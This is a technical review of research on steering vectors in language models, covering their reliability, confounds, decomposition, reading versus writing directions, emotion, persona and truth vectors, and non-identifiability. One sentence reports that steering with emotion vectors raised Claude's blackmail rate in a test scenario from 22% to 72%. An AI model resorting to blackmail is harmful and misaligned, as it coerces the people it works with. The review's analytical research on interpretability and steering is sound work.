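*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) found that a steering vector's effect varies widely from one input to the next. How well steering worked depended more on the dataset than on the model. Part of the variation came from spurious biases, which Braun describes as a preference for particular answers, such as "A" or "Yes". Many vectors still worked when the prompts changed, but for several concepts a reasonable change in the prompt stopped them from working.

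*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) investigates why some behaviours resist steering. The researchers used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each testing one behaviour, such as preferring $10 now to $100 in a week. They built each vector from pairs of answers to 250 questions, as Panickssery and colleagues had done, then measured how much it changed the log odds of the answer that shows the behaviour on 500 new questions.

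They repeated this with seven types of training prompt, which combined a supplied answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. The ranges below cover all seven.

| Datasets | Average change in log odds | Questions on which steering had the opposite effect |
|---|---|---|
| Six most steerable | 2.12 to 3.15 | 10–23% |
| All 36 | 0.58 to 1.30 | 29–43% |
| Least steerable | −1.19 to 0.34 | 43–60% |

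Across all the datasets, steering multiplied the odds of the desired answer by 1.8 to 3.7, but it made that answer less likely on roughly a third of the questions. No prompt type was clearly best.

### Agreement and separation as predictors

Braun and colleagues found that directional agreement predicts which behaviours can be steered. They ranked the datasets by how well steering worked and divided them into six groups. Mean agreement fell steadily from 0.48 in the most steerable group to 0.19 in the least. Across the datasets, agreement had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the average effect and −0.78 with the share of questions on which steering had the opposite effect.

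The second correlation is better evidence. By the formula above, the steering vector is about half as long as a typical difference when agreement is 0.48, but only a fifth as long when it is 0.19. The lengths Braun measured fit this. Most of the experiments added each vector at its original length, so behaviours with low agreement got a weaker push. That may account for some of the 0.76, but it doesn't explain why steering so often moved answers the wrong way.

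Braun and colleagues also measured how well the two sets of activations separate along the steering vector. Their measure is the distance between the two means divided by the typical spread around them:

d′ = |μ₁ − μ₀| / σ

The activations form two tight clusters for corrigibility, which is easy to steer, but overlapping clusters for belief in average utilitarianism, which is hard to steer. Cluster separation and agreement both predicted steering success, but they had a rank correlation of 0.71 with each other, so the two findings are not independent.

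In Braun's thesis, classifiers learned directions that separated the activations with little or no overlap, even for behaviours that resisted steering. This shows very little, because Braun fitted and evaluated each classifier on the same 1,000 activations. A linear classifier can separate 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions under almost any labelling.

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) compared 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. They found almost no correlation (−0.045) between the size of the difference between positive and negative examples and how strongly the steered text showed the behaviour. This doesn't contradict Braun and colleagues, because Bas and Novak didn't measure directional agreement or divide the difference by the spread. It's also unclear what they did measure, because the paper describes it once as a difference in activations and once as a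 difference in trait scores.

In their study, steering worked much better for personality traits than for public figures such as Marie Curie. For traits, steering scored 90.8 out of 100, compared with 87.9 for prompting the same model. For public figures, steering scored only 51.4, compared with 89.1 for prompting. Imitating Curie takes facts about her life as well as a manner of speaking, and adding the same vector at every token is probably a poor way to supply both.

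Braun concludes that steering is unreliable mainly because of how the model represents the behaviour, and that the hard cases may need a more flexible method than a constant vector. This is plausible, but the thesis includes no test of a more flexible method on the hard datasets, and the correlations come from one model answering multiple-choice questions. More flexible methods also have more parameters to estimate. For this model, a constant vector has 4,096, while a general linear map has 16.8 million.

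### High agreement from a confound

Agreement can be lower when the pairs are carefully balanced and higher when they contain a confound. Suppose that showing a behaviour shifts the activation by (1, 0), while the answer letter shifts it by (0, 1) for "A" and (0, −1) for "B". If the answer that shows the behaviour is "A" in half the pairs and "B" in the rest, the differences are (1, 2) and (1, −2). The steering vector is (1, 0), which correctly matches the behaviour's shift, but agreement is only 0.45.

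If that answer is always "A", every difference is (1, 2) and agreement is 1. The steering vector then mostly represents the letter, and its cosine with the behaviour's shift is only 0.45. High agreement therefore shows that the differences are consistent, but not what they represent.

Something similar may have happened when Braun began every positive training prompt for a behaviour with the same instruction to show it, and every negative prompt with an instruction to avoid it. Agreement rose so much that, in most datasets, a vector from ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from the full dataset. But steering became only slightly more reliable, moving 29% of questions the wrong way instead of 33%, and the average change in log odds shrank from 1.30 to 0.91. Because the instructions were worded the same in every pair, their effect on the activations could raise agreement without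 making the vector a better match for the behaviour.

### Two-sided concepts and subspaces

A difference of means can be zero even for a concept that the model represents clearly. Suppose one axis measures sentiment, with glowing reviews at 1, scathing ones at −1 and neutral ones at 0. To get a vector for strong opinions, a researcher might take equal numbers of glowing and scathing reviews and subtract the mean of neutral reviews from their mean. Both means are 0, so the difference is also 0, even though distance from 0 along the axis perfectly separates strong opinions from neutral ones.

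Instead of adding a vector, one can multiply the activation by a matrix that preserves some directions and shrinks others. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, compute such a matrix, called a conceptor, from activations on both positive and negative texts. Let σⱼ be the average squared projection of these activations onto their j-th principal direction. The conceptor multiplies the component along that direction by

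σⱼ / (σⱼ + α⁻²)

where α is a setting. With α = 10, a direction with σⱼ = 1 keeps 99% of its component, while one with σⱼ = 0.001 keeps 9%.

For sentiment in two Gemma models, the top ten principal directions of activations from pooled positive and negative texts contained at least 95% of the squared length of the difference between the positive and negative means. The top ten from positive or negative texts alone contained about 10%. Much of this gap is expected, because pooling the texts makes the difference between positive and negative a source of variation. The gap doesn't show that sentiment needs all ten directions.

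Pooling discards the labels, so a conceptor may make a text more opinionated, but it can't be made to favour positive texts because it contains no record of which texts were positive. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues' inference that a conceptor can achieve any effect that an added vector can therefore doesn't follow. In practice, though, conceptors matched or outperformed added vectors at layers where concepts occupied several directions, and 13% of their outputs were degenerate, compared with 58% for added vectors.

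Cosine similarity can be extended to subspaces. If the columns of A and B are orthonormal and give the top k directions for two concepts, the overlap is the sum of the squared entries of AᵀB, divided by k. It is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. With ten directions per concept, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues report an overlap of about 0.19 between sentiment and political leaning and 0.34 between sentiment and depression. Their formula doesn't centre the activations, so one of the ten directions is probably close to the mean that all activations share. That direction alone would add about 0.1 to every overlap.

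### Steps around a circle

Adding a vector also fails for "one day later" in models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The seven steps from each day to the next lead back to the start, so their mean is exactly zero. If the days are evenly spaced around the origin, moving forward by a day requires a rotation of 360/7, or 51.4, degrees:

(x, y) → (x cos 51.4° − y sin 51.4°, x sin 51.4° + y cos 51.4°)

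No constant vector can do this for every day, but one direction is enough for a different task, detecting a particular day. On a circle of radius 1, the projection onto Tuesday's direction is 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and below zero for the other days.

### Splitting a steering vector into parts

A broad concept may combine several narrower ones. Suppose medical text comes in four equally common kinds, each of which shifts activations by 1 along its own axis. The mean shift is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), with a length of ½, so directional agreement is 0.5. That is close to the 0.48 for Braun and colleagues' most steerable group, even though the vector mixes four unrelated directions. Someone who wants text about diseases but not cell biology would need to separate those directions.

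Sparse autoencoders seem made for this, since they rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. Each feature has a weight of roughly

max(0, w·x + b)

where x is the activation and the autoencoder has learned the vector w and the constant b. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, showed that applying this directly to a steering vector gives misleading results. When they decomposed a corrigibility vector for the model Gemma 2 2B, the two strongest features had weights of 95.0 and 36.3. They then decomposed a vector of zeros, which contains nothing to find. The same two features came out on top, with weights of 89.1 and 35.9.

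The autoencoder's constants cause this. Ordinary activations have a large negative projection onto the strongest feature, and the autoencoder adds a constant of 86.2 that brings the usual weight back to about zero. Taking a difference of means cancels this shared component, but the autoencoder still adds the constant. Lengthening the steering vector to match a normal activation doesn't help, because the shared component is still missing.

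The autoencoder also can't assign negative weights, which is a separate problem because a steering vector can work partly by suppressing features. Of the features active on either kind of prompt, 51.2% were more active on the prompts without corrigibility, so their weights in the steering vector should be negative. The autoencoder sets negative weights to zero, and it may then give a positive weight to another feature that points nearly the opposite way. Mayne and colleagues found a pair like this with a cosine of −0.82. The steering vector suppressed one feature, but the decomposition showed the vector boosting the other, which was rarely active on either kind of prompt.

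One fix keeps the autoencoder's features but finds their weights by direct optimisation, which avoids the constants. But if the weights can be negative, the same change can be described as less of one feature or more of its near-opposite. Mayne and colleagues suggested decomposing the positive and negative activations separately, then subtracting one set of weights from the other. The autoencoder then receives only ordinary activations, and the resulting weights can be negative, but they include the errors of both decompositions.

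In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) train a small autoencoder on the differences themselves. They match each positive activation with the most similar negative one, subtract, and learn just 16 directions from the results. The autoencoder reconstructs each difference with only positive weights and no constant. Positive weights cause less trouble here because the autoencoder can learn a separate direction for suppressing a feature. They then steer with each direction, have a language model describe how the text changes, and keep the directions that are relevant, distinct and consistent with their descriptions.

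They tried this on medical answers compared with general ones. In one layer of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5, the method found separate directions for cell signalling and gene regulation, treatments and procedures, research findings, and diseases and complications. To measure consistency, they steered answers to 128 general instructions, had a language model name the main concept that steering added to each answer, and compared the names using text embeddings. The average cosine similarity was 0.33 for the separate directions and 0.21 for the original vector. Across two datasets, two models and two layers, the separate directions were more consistent on average in seven of eight cases. In the eighth, the original vector was already narrowly about cyberattacks.

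Filtering explains part of this advantage. When Hiramatsu and colleagues applied the same filter to randomly chosen differences, those that passed also improved on the original vector, though in most cases fewer passed and they were less consistent than the learned directions. The learned directions don't add up exactly to the original vector. Several positive activations can be matched with the same negative one, so the average of the matched differences isn't the plain difference of means.

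The method can still reveal parts of a vector that have opposite effects. For example, in a vector built by subtracting safe answers from unsafe ones, it found directions that made the model decline requests.

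## Directions that read a concept and directions that write it

A reading vector is a direction used to detect a concept by projecting a model's activations onto it. A writing vector is the direction that, when added to the activations, most raises the model's score for the concept's name. A direction can work reliably for reading and still have little effect when added. A difference of means comes from comparing texts, so it is a reading vector. Researchers often use it for writing too, and take successful steering as a sign that they have found the concept.

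### Deriving the writing vector

Gangloff derives the writing vector from the layers that come after the intervention. Let f be the residual stream after the last layer. The model normalises f and takes its dot product with the stored vector γ(y) of each token y. The result is the token's score, or logit:

logit(y) = k(y)·f / rms(f)

Here rms(f) is the root mean square of f's entries, and k(y) is γ(y) with each entry multiplied by the normalisation's learned factor. Now add a small vector δ at an earlier layer. For a small enough change, the combined effect of the later layers is roughly linear, so f changes by Jδ, where J is the Jacobian. If we ignore the slight change in rms(f), the logit changes by

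k(y)·Jδ / rms(f) = (Jᵀk(y))·δ / rms(f)

For a given length of δ, this is largest when δ points along

w(y) = Jᵀk(y)

which is the writing vector for y. J varies from text to text, so Gangloff averages it over short excerpts from news articles. The resulting w(y) works well on typical text, though not necessarily in any particular sentence. It also raises the logit, which isn't quite the same as raising the probability. If all the k(y) share a component, part of the push raises every token's logit equally and changes no probabilities.

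The reading vector v depends on the researcher's texts and the layers before the intervention, while the writing vector depends on the layers after it and the stored vector for one token. Training may bring the two vectors closer, since information that later layers never use can't improve the model's predictions, but they need not match.

Suppose a concept shifts activations by v = (10, 1), and the later layers use only the second entry to set the logit of the concept's name. The direction that writes the name is then w = (0, 1). Projecting onto v detects the concept well, but the cosine between v and w is 1/√101, or about 0.10. Adding v therefore raises the name's logit about a tenth as much as adding a vector of the same length along w. At its full length, though, v changes the second entry by 1, as much as a text that expresses the concept does. A low cosine means that most of the difference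 between texts with and without the concept has little to do with writing its name, but the model may still use the concept.

### Emotion vectors

The strongest case for vectors that both read and write a concept comes from research on emotions. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, built vectors for 171 emotions. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) describes that method and repeats much of it on Google's Gemma 2 27B.

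For each of 171 emotions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics without naming the emotion, for a total of 205,200 stories. To get a vector for each emotion, the researchers averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onward, averaged the results over that emotion's stories, and subtracted the mean over all emotions. Every emotion had the same topics, so the topics were balanced. To remove other confounds, the researchers took the principal components that explained half the variance in neutral dialogues and projected them out of every vector.

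The vectors' main axes resemble human ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense or activated it is):

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma's input vectors alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by first component | about 27% | 26.7% | 23.1% |
| Its correlation with valence | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Variance explained by second component | about 14% | 13.4% | 14.5% |
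| Its correlation with arousal | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.18 |

Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated, because the match appeared only in later layers and only with the full set of emotions. The last column comes from averaging the stories' input vectors before any layer had processed them. Much of the valence axis is already present in these averages, as expected if pleasant and unpleasant stories use different words. Most of the arousal axis seems to come from the layers.

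On new documents, Gemma's emotion vectors responded to emotionally relevant passages, but at least 52% of the vectors peaked on tokens with no conceptual content of their own. Even when a document contained the emotion's name, the peak fell on that word only 6.1% of the time.

Sofroniew and colleagues tested what the vectors write by taking each one's dot product with the stored token vectors, which is equivalent to the formula above with J replaced by the identity. The top tokens for guilt in Claude were "guilt", "conscience", "guilty", "shame" and "blamed". Gemma's lists were noisier. In a related test at each of Gemma's 46 layers, the median rank of an emotion's own name was around 20,000 out of 256,000 tokens at layer 21, but around 5,400 at layer 23. The vectors had some valence structure well before these layers, so they read emotion concepts at earlier layers than they wrote them.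 Part of that delay may come from the method, which leaves out the computation in later layers.

Steering changed behaviour as well as vocabulary. Gangloff reports that steering with emotion vectors raised Claude's rate of blackmail from 22% to 72% in one scenario, and that large effects began when the added vector was only 5% as long as a typical activation. Hollowell did no steering, so the replication covers only reading and geometry.

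These results concern emotion concepts, and Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that Claude feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) accepts that the vectors influence output but argues that they don't reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation the way emotions do in animals.

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) showed that one effect of an emotion vector does not come just from making emotional words more likely. In each of seven open models, they built a difference-of-means valence vector from pleasant and unpleasant passages and removed ten principal components of neutral text from it. Without steering, the model wrote passages about two meaningless "zones", such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. They then ran the finished text through the model again, adding the vector only at the tokens about one zone. With steering off again, they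 asked the model which zone it would continue in.

The visible text was the same in every condition, so the vector could affect the choice only through the keys and values the model had stored for later tokens to attend to. In five of the seven models (all but Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B), the choice shifted reliably towards the zone with pleasant steering and away from the zone with unpleasant steering, and stronger steering had a larger effect. Random directions had much smaller effects. The effect was about as large when the passages described another person's visit, so the models seem to have treated the valence as a property of the zone.

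Steering vectors can still change more than the intended concept. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), steering towards pleasantness raised the arousal of the output by 0.49, about as much as steering along the arousal direction did (0.50). Steering towards unpleasantness also raised it, by 0.22. The paper attributes this to language, since people rate both very pleasant and very unpleasant words as more arousing, but it is still a problem for anyone who wants to change valence alone. Arousal steering also changed how often the model refused requests.

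Steering one way along a direction can also degrade the text more than steering the other way. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three blind raters agreed that steering along a probe direction separating joy from anger changed the tone as intended. The text stayed fluent when steered towards joy but was mostly garbled profanity when steered towards anger.

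### Persona vectors and truth directions

Chen and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to character traits in *Persona Vectors*. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a plain-language description of a trait to compute its vector as a difference of means. Subtracting the vector during generation suppresses the trait, even if fine-tuning introduced it by accident.

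Chen and colleagues also found that fine-tuning changed a trait more when it moved the model's activations further along the corresponding vector. This is good evidence that the vectors can be used to read traits, because they came from the model before fine-tuning and still tracked its later behaviour. It's weaker evidence that movement along a vector caused the trait to change, since fine-tuning changes many other things at the same time.

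Truth directions are harder to assess because true and false statements can differ in wording. Marks and Tegmark (2023) reported directions that separate the two and carry over from one dataset to another. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their probes with a classifier that uses only words and short phrases. After training on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, the wording classifier scored 0.49 on Spanish–English translations, about chance. The probes scored 0.97 in models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, so they detected more than wording.

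The same probes did badly when they were trained only on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" ones. The wording classifier scored 0.00, and the probes scored 0.07 in the smaller model and 0.55 in the larger. A score near zero means a classifier has found a real pattern and applied it backwards. It may have learned whether the first number is the larger one, which makes a statement true in the first dataset and false in the second. With both kinds of statement in the training data, the order of the numbers no longer predicts whether a statement is true.

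The prompt also affects how well truth probes transfer between tasks. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe trained on one arithmetic task separated true from false factual statements with a score of 0.96 (0.5 is chance), while a probe trained on another arithmetic task did poorly. When the prompt included an instruction to assess truth, the scores rose to 1.00 and 0.96. On harder tasks, probes still failed to transfer because the activations for true and false statements overlapped too much. Instructions also changed the probe directions, which is evidence against a single truth direction.

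Two probes that detect truth with similar accuracy can also differ in how much they influence the model. Gangloff cites Marks and Tegmark's finding that difference-of-means probes have more causal influence than logistic probes of similar accuracy. Li and colleagues found that steering with a difference of means worked better than steering with the weights of the best probe.

The three kinds of direction do not support the same claims:

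| Claim | Emotion vectors | Persona vectors | Truth directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the concept | Yes, including on natural text | Yes, including after fine-tuning | Yes for simple statements, often not for harder ones |
| Causes the behaviour | Yes | Yes | Some evidence |
| Affects little else | No | Not established | Not established |
| Is the only such direction | Not established | Not established | Evidence against |
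| Has angles that mirror meaning | Yes for valence, partly for arousal | Not established | Not tested here |

### Mathematical concepts that vectors read but barely write

Gangloff measured reading and writing vectors for 48 emotions and 136 mathematical concepts in the two DeepSeek Qwen models. The emotion vectors came from texts that never named the emotion, while many of the mathematical texts did name their concept, which if anything should have favoured the mathematical vectors. The writing vector covers only one token, so for longer names such as "metric space" Gangloff used the first token as a rough substitute. The main comparison of cosines therefore includes only the 43 emotions and 15 mathematical concepts with single-token names.

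For emotions, the average cosine between the reading and writing vectors was 0.06 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.09 in the 32-billion-parameter model. The two vectors are far from parallel, but these cosines are several times the chance level for random directions, which is about 0.017 in the smaller model and 0.014 in the larger one. Most mathematical concepts were near chance, with median cosines of 0.02 in the smaller model and 0.01 in the larger one.

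A cosine of 0.06 could still mean only that unpleasant emotions promote unpleasant words in general. To check, Gangloff repeatedly drew 12 concepts of the same kind and counted how often a concept's reading vector had its highest cosine with the writing vector of its own name. Chance is 1 in 12, or 0.08. Removing the top two principal components didn't lower the rate for emotions, so the matches don't depend only on broad axes such as valence. Gangloff also added each reading vector while the model processed fixed texts, and ranked all tokens by how much their log probability rose. The table shows the results for all names, with mathematical names split into common words, such as "ring" and "field", and technical terms.

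| | Emotions | Mathematics, common words | Mathematics, technical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own name identified, 32B model, layer 40 of 64 | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Own name identified, 32B model, layer 60 of 64 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Median rank of name when steering, 7B model | 46–60 | 160–200 | 1,500–3,800 |
| Median rank of name when steering, 32B model | 20–40 | 1,900–3,700 | 16,000–29,000 |

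The writing vector put the name at a median rank of 1 in every group, so the models can write these names when steered with a suitable vector. Random directions gave median ranks between 3,500 and 106,000. In the larger model, the reading vectors for technical terms did no better than some random directions. The reading vectors identify mathematical names much more often near the output, but the steering took place around the middle of each network.

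The linear approximation shows how far a low cosine weakens the effect on the name. Adding the reading vector with length α changes the activation by α cos(v, w) along the writing vector. Adding the writing vector with length β changes it by β. The two raise the name's logit equally when

α = β / cos(v, w)

To match the writing vector's effect, a reading vector must be 50 times as long if the cosine between them is 0.02, and 100 times as long if it is 0.01. For emotions, the cosines are 0.09 and 0.06, so the reading vector must be about 11 or 17 times as long. Gangloff tested the writing vector at 0.36 times the length of a typical activation. Matching its effect with a typical mathematical reading vector would take a push 18 to 36 times as long as the activation. The text became incoherent when the push exceeded about 0.55 times the activation's length.

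An emotion vector would have to be 4 to 6 times as long as an activation to match the writing vector, which is also far too long. Emotion vectors still steer at much lower strengths. They can do so without raising the name as efficiently as possible, since anxious text need not contain the word "anxiety". The approximation also holds only for small changes, and 0.36 is not small. It still predicts the pattern across mathematical concepts fairly well, as concepts with higher cosines tended to have better ranks (rank correlation of −0.75 in the smaller model and −0.85 in the larger). The names of the ten mathematical concepts with the highest cosines had median ranks of 13 and 131 in the two models.

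Steering had little effect on what the models wrote about mathematics. On simple questions, the smaller model used a concept's name at most 0.01 times per 100 words, with or without steering. On texts about a special case of the concept, adding the vector raised the frequency from 0.51 to 0.73 per 100 words, and subtracting it lowered the frequency to 0.33. The vector could therefore change how often the model mentioned a relevant concept, but it didn't introduce the concept elsewhere.

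Gangloff tested whether the judge, a second language model, could have missed text that moved towards the concept without naming it. Adding one sentence about the concept, without its name, to unsteered answers to the simple questions raised the reading by 0.15 standard deviations. The judge detected the change, with a net score of 0.33, where 0 means no difference. Steering raised the reading by 0.21 standard deviations, but the judge's score stayed between 0.00 and 0.01. Readings of steered text can therefore rise without a visible change in its subject. At very high steering strengths the readings became meaningless, and *subtracting* a concept raised its reading by 28 to 209 standard deviations.

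Gangloff suggests that emotions differ because they affect the tone of almost every sentence and so change which words are likely to come next. In mathematics, the likely next words are often connectives such as "so" and "then", whatever the concept. If this is right, steering should work better for techniques with distinctive phrases, such as induction with its "base case", and at points where the next word could name a mathematical object. Gangloff hasn't tested this or run the full set of steering experiments on emotion vectors. The comparison with the blackmail result also involves different models, layers and measures of success.

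### Detection and steering on AxBench

The gap between reading and writing also appears outside mathematics. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods for detecting and steering concepts at two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. They sampled 500 concepts for each task and gave each method 144 training examples per concept. A text's detection score was the highest projection among its tokens. Some test texts used a related word in another sense, so a method couldn't succeed just by recognising the word.

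The overall steering score was the harmonic mean of the ratings for concept, relevance and fluency, so a low rating on any one of them lowers the whole score. Steering so strongly that the output mentions the concept but is gibberish therefore gets a very low score.

Wu and colleagues found that difference-of-means vectors were among the best at detecting concepts, but prompting steered better than every other method, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task. A single direction can sometimes work for both. When they trained one vector per concept to separate labelled texts and to make the desired responses more likely when added, it was competitive at detection and steering. A difference of means isn't chosen for its effect on what the model writes, so it's unsurprising that it detects concepts better than it steers.

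Later results narrow the gap for some concepts. Xenos and colleagues' projection steered better on AxBench than the plain difference of means. In Bas and Novak's comparison, steering worked slightly better than prompting for personality traits, but not for public figures.

### Recreating a state or pushing the answer

A vector can write a concept without recreating the internal state the model has when the concept is actually present. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, began with a case where they knew how the state should change. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state was a bit that depended on the order of the moves.

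The researchers used differences of means to switch the bit inside the model at the token that recorded it, while leaving the printed token unchanged. The model then applied the next move to the new value, as it should if the edit had changed the state, 80% of the time under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for equivalent edits in random directions. When the researchers changed the next move, the predicted state changed accordingly, which a push towards a fixed answer couldn't produce. One direction was enough to hold the bit under the first set of rules, and two were enough under the second. The main results also held in a Mistral model.

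They then tried a function vector, which averages the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task correctly. Under the first set of rules, it produced the target state 64% of the time, which looks fairly similar to the edit's 80%. But the median cosine similarity between the two changes was only 0.25, and at most 13% of the function vector's squared length lay in the subspace that held the bit. So two interventions can have similar results while changing the model's activations in largely different ways.

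Next, Shih and colleagues tested whether function vectors recreate a natural state in two tasks, changing verbs to the past tense in a Qwen model and translating English into Spanish in a Llama model. They gave each model ten worked examples with the answers shuffled, so they no longer demonstrated the task. They then changed the last token's activation at one layer and measured how far this restored the model's preference for the right answer. A score of 1 means the change had the same effect as copying in the last token's activations from an unshuffled prompt at that layer and every later one.

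| Change at a single layer | Qwen, past tense | Llama, translation |
|---|---|---|
| Copying in the activation from the unshuffled prompt | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Adding the function vector at the length of the natural difference | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Adding the function vector at its usual strength | 0.54 | 0.82 |

Only the full-strength function vectors had much effect, and they were 77 and 26 times as long as the median natural difference. Copying in the natural activation at that layer had little effect, though it should have worked if the vectors worked by recreating that activation. When the researchers kept the task but changed which labels stood for the answers, the models without steering followed the new labels, but part of the steering effect stayed with the old ones. The vectors therefore seem to work partly by promoting particular words.

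The copying test covers one token at one early layer in each model, and Shih and colleagues chose settings where steering was already effective. Later layers can still attend to the shuffled examples at earlier tokens, which may undo a correct activation at the last token. The natural state could also be spread over several tokens or form only in later layers. The results show that these two vectors didn't work by restoring the activation where the researchers added them, but other steering vectors might work that way.

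Emotion vectors would be a good next test. The size of a push, even one of only 0.05 times the length of a typical activation, should be compared with the natural difference between emotional and neutral text. This kind of comparison showed the unusual size of the push in Shih and colleagues' experiments.

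## Whether steering can single out a direction

Shih and colleagues got similar results from two largely different interventions, so a steering vector that works may not be the only one that does. A steering vector is unique if no other direction has the same effect, and specific if arbitrary directions don't have it.

A steering vector can work far better than a random vector without being the only one that works. Suppose a model's activations have 4,096 entries and its politeness depends only on the first. Adding (1, 0, 0, …), (1, 5, 0, …) or (1, 0, −3, …) raises politeness by the same amount. A random vector as long as the longest of these typically has a first entry of only about 0.08, so it affects politeness far less.

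### The null-space argument

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering vectors can't be unique. Let J be the Jacobian from the activation at the steered layer to the model's scores for every possible next token. Adding a small vector v changes the scores by about Jv. The null space of J is the set of vectors n for which Jn = 0, and for any of these

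J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

To first order, v and v + n therefore have the same effect. If the null space contains a nonzero vector, it also contains every multiple of that vector, so infinitely many vectors in different directions steer the model as v does.

The invented fear model has a null space of this kind because no later layer uses its first number. The vectors (400, 3, 0) and (−400, 3, 0) therefore have the same effect as the fear vector, (4, 3, 0), although the first two point in almost exactly opposite directions.

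Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on Llama 3.1 8B and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait they built a difference-of-means vector from 50 pairs of prompts, added it at the middle layer and scored the output with classifiers. They compared these scores with those from other vectors using Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. They treated two vectors' effects as equivalent if the absolute value of d was below 0.2.

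| What they compared with v | Cohen's d, absolute value |
|---|---|
| v plus a perpendicular vector of length 1, average of 10 | 0.06–0.19 |
| v plus a perpendicular vector of length 1, average of 50 | 0.08–0.29 |
| First principal component of the same activations | 0.005–0.25 |
| v plus a perpendicular vector, on familiar and new kinds of prompt | up to about 0.7 |

The principal components had cosines between −0.54 and 0.32 with the difference-of-means vectors. The lowest, −0.54, was for sentiment in Llama, where d was 0.19, so two vectors pointing in partly opposite directions seemed to have nearly the same effect. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the work, reports that the perturbed vectors were 95–100% as effective as the original.

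### Null and nearly null directions

The algebra is correct, but J may not have an exact null space. It has one row per token in the vocabulary, usually more than 50,000, and one column per entry of the activation, so its shape doesn't guarantee a null space.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed exact Jacobians for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The direction that a layer amplifies most typically grew between a hundred and a million times as much as the one it amplifies least. Those ratios are large but finite, so no layer erases a direction completely, and neither does a stack of them. (The final normalisation does erase one, the direction of the final activation itself, but that direction differs from prompt to prompt.)

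Many directions may still be nearly null. Fernando and Guitchounts measured effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions over which the response is spread. Out of 4,096, it was about 436 for the last layer alone and 7 for all 32 layers together. But the other directions can have influence even when the effective rank is low. A map that multiplies one direction by 100 and leaves the other 4,095 unchanged has an effective rank of only about 20.

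The null directions must also be the same for every prompt, because J changes with the prompt. If J had rank 60 on each prompt and the Jacobians were unrelated, 69 prompts would be enough to leave no shared null direction in 4,096 dimensions. But real Jacobians overlap. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) models them as a part shared by all contexts plus a part specific to each context. The shared null space depends on how large the context-specific part is.

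Averaging the Jacobians, as Gangloff did to get writing vectors, doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the Jacobian is (1, 1) on half of all prompts and (1, −1) on the rest. The average is (1, 0), so adding (0, 1) seems to have no effect, but it changes the output on every prompt. Ostrow and colleagues show that in four open models the average Jacobian differs noticeably from the individual ones.

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size of the null space from the activations instead of from J. Over 200 prompts, the activations varied appreciably in only 57 to 63 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions and 116 to 139 of Qwen's 2,048. But if each prompt contributed one activation, the count couldn't have exceeded 199 in any model. Steering along a direction in which activations don't vary can also have a large effect, as with the third number in the invented fear model. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge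 they haven't verified that the two kinds of null space are the same.

### Short additions and small effects

The main test adds perpendicular vectors of length 1, which may be much shorter than v. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports steering vectors with lengths of up to about 24 in a Llama 3.2 model and 1,150 in a Qwen3 model. Lengths in other models will differ, but even if v had a length of only 10, the perturbed vector's cosine similarity to v would be 0.995. Vectors this similar should have similar effects whether or not J has a null space.

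Venkatesh and Kurapath's appendix includes a better test, in which the perpendicular vector is as long as v. They measured how far each addition moved the next-token scores. Adding the perpendicular vector on top of v moved the scores 54–105% as far as adding v alone had, whereas a null vector would not have moved them.

They draw the opposite conclusion because this movement was only 0.47 to 0.73 times the distance between the scores under v and the scores under an unrelated random vector of the same length. But a model without a null space can give the same ratios. If v has length L, then v and v + n differ by a vector of length L, while v and an unrelated vector are nearly perpendicular, so they differ by a vector of length about √2 L. If the scores responded equally to every direction, the ratio would be about 1/√2, or 0.71. Qwen's five ratios lie between 0.67 and 0.73. Llama's are lower,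 as expected if v moves the scores more than a random vector does. That would make v specific, but it would not show whether v is unique.

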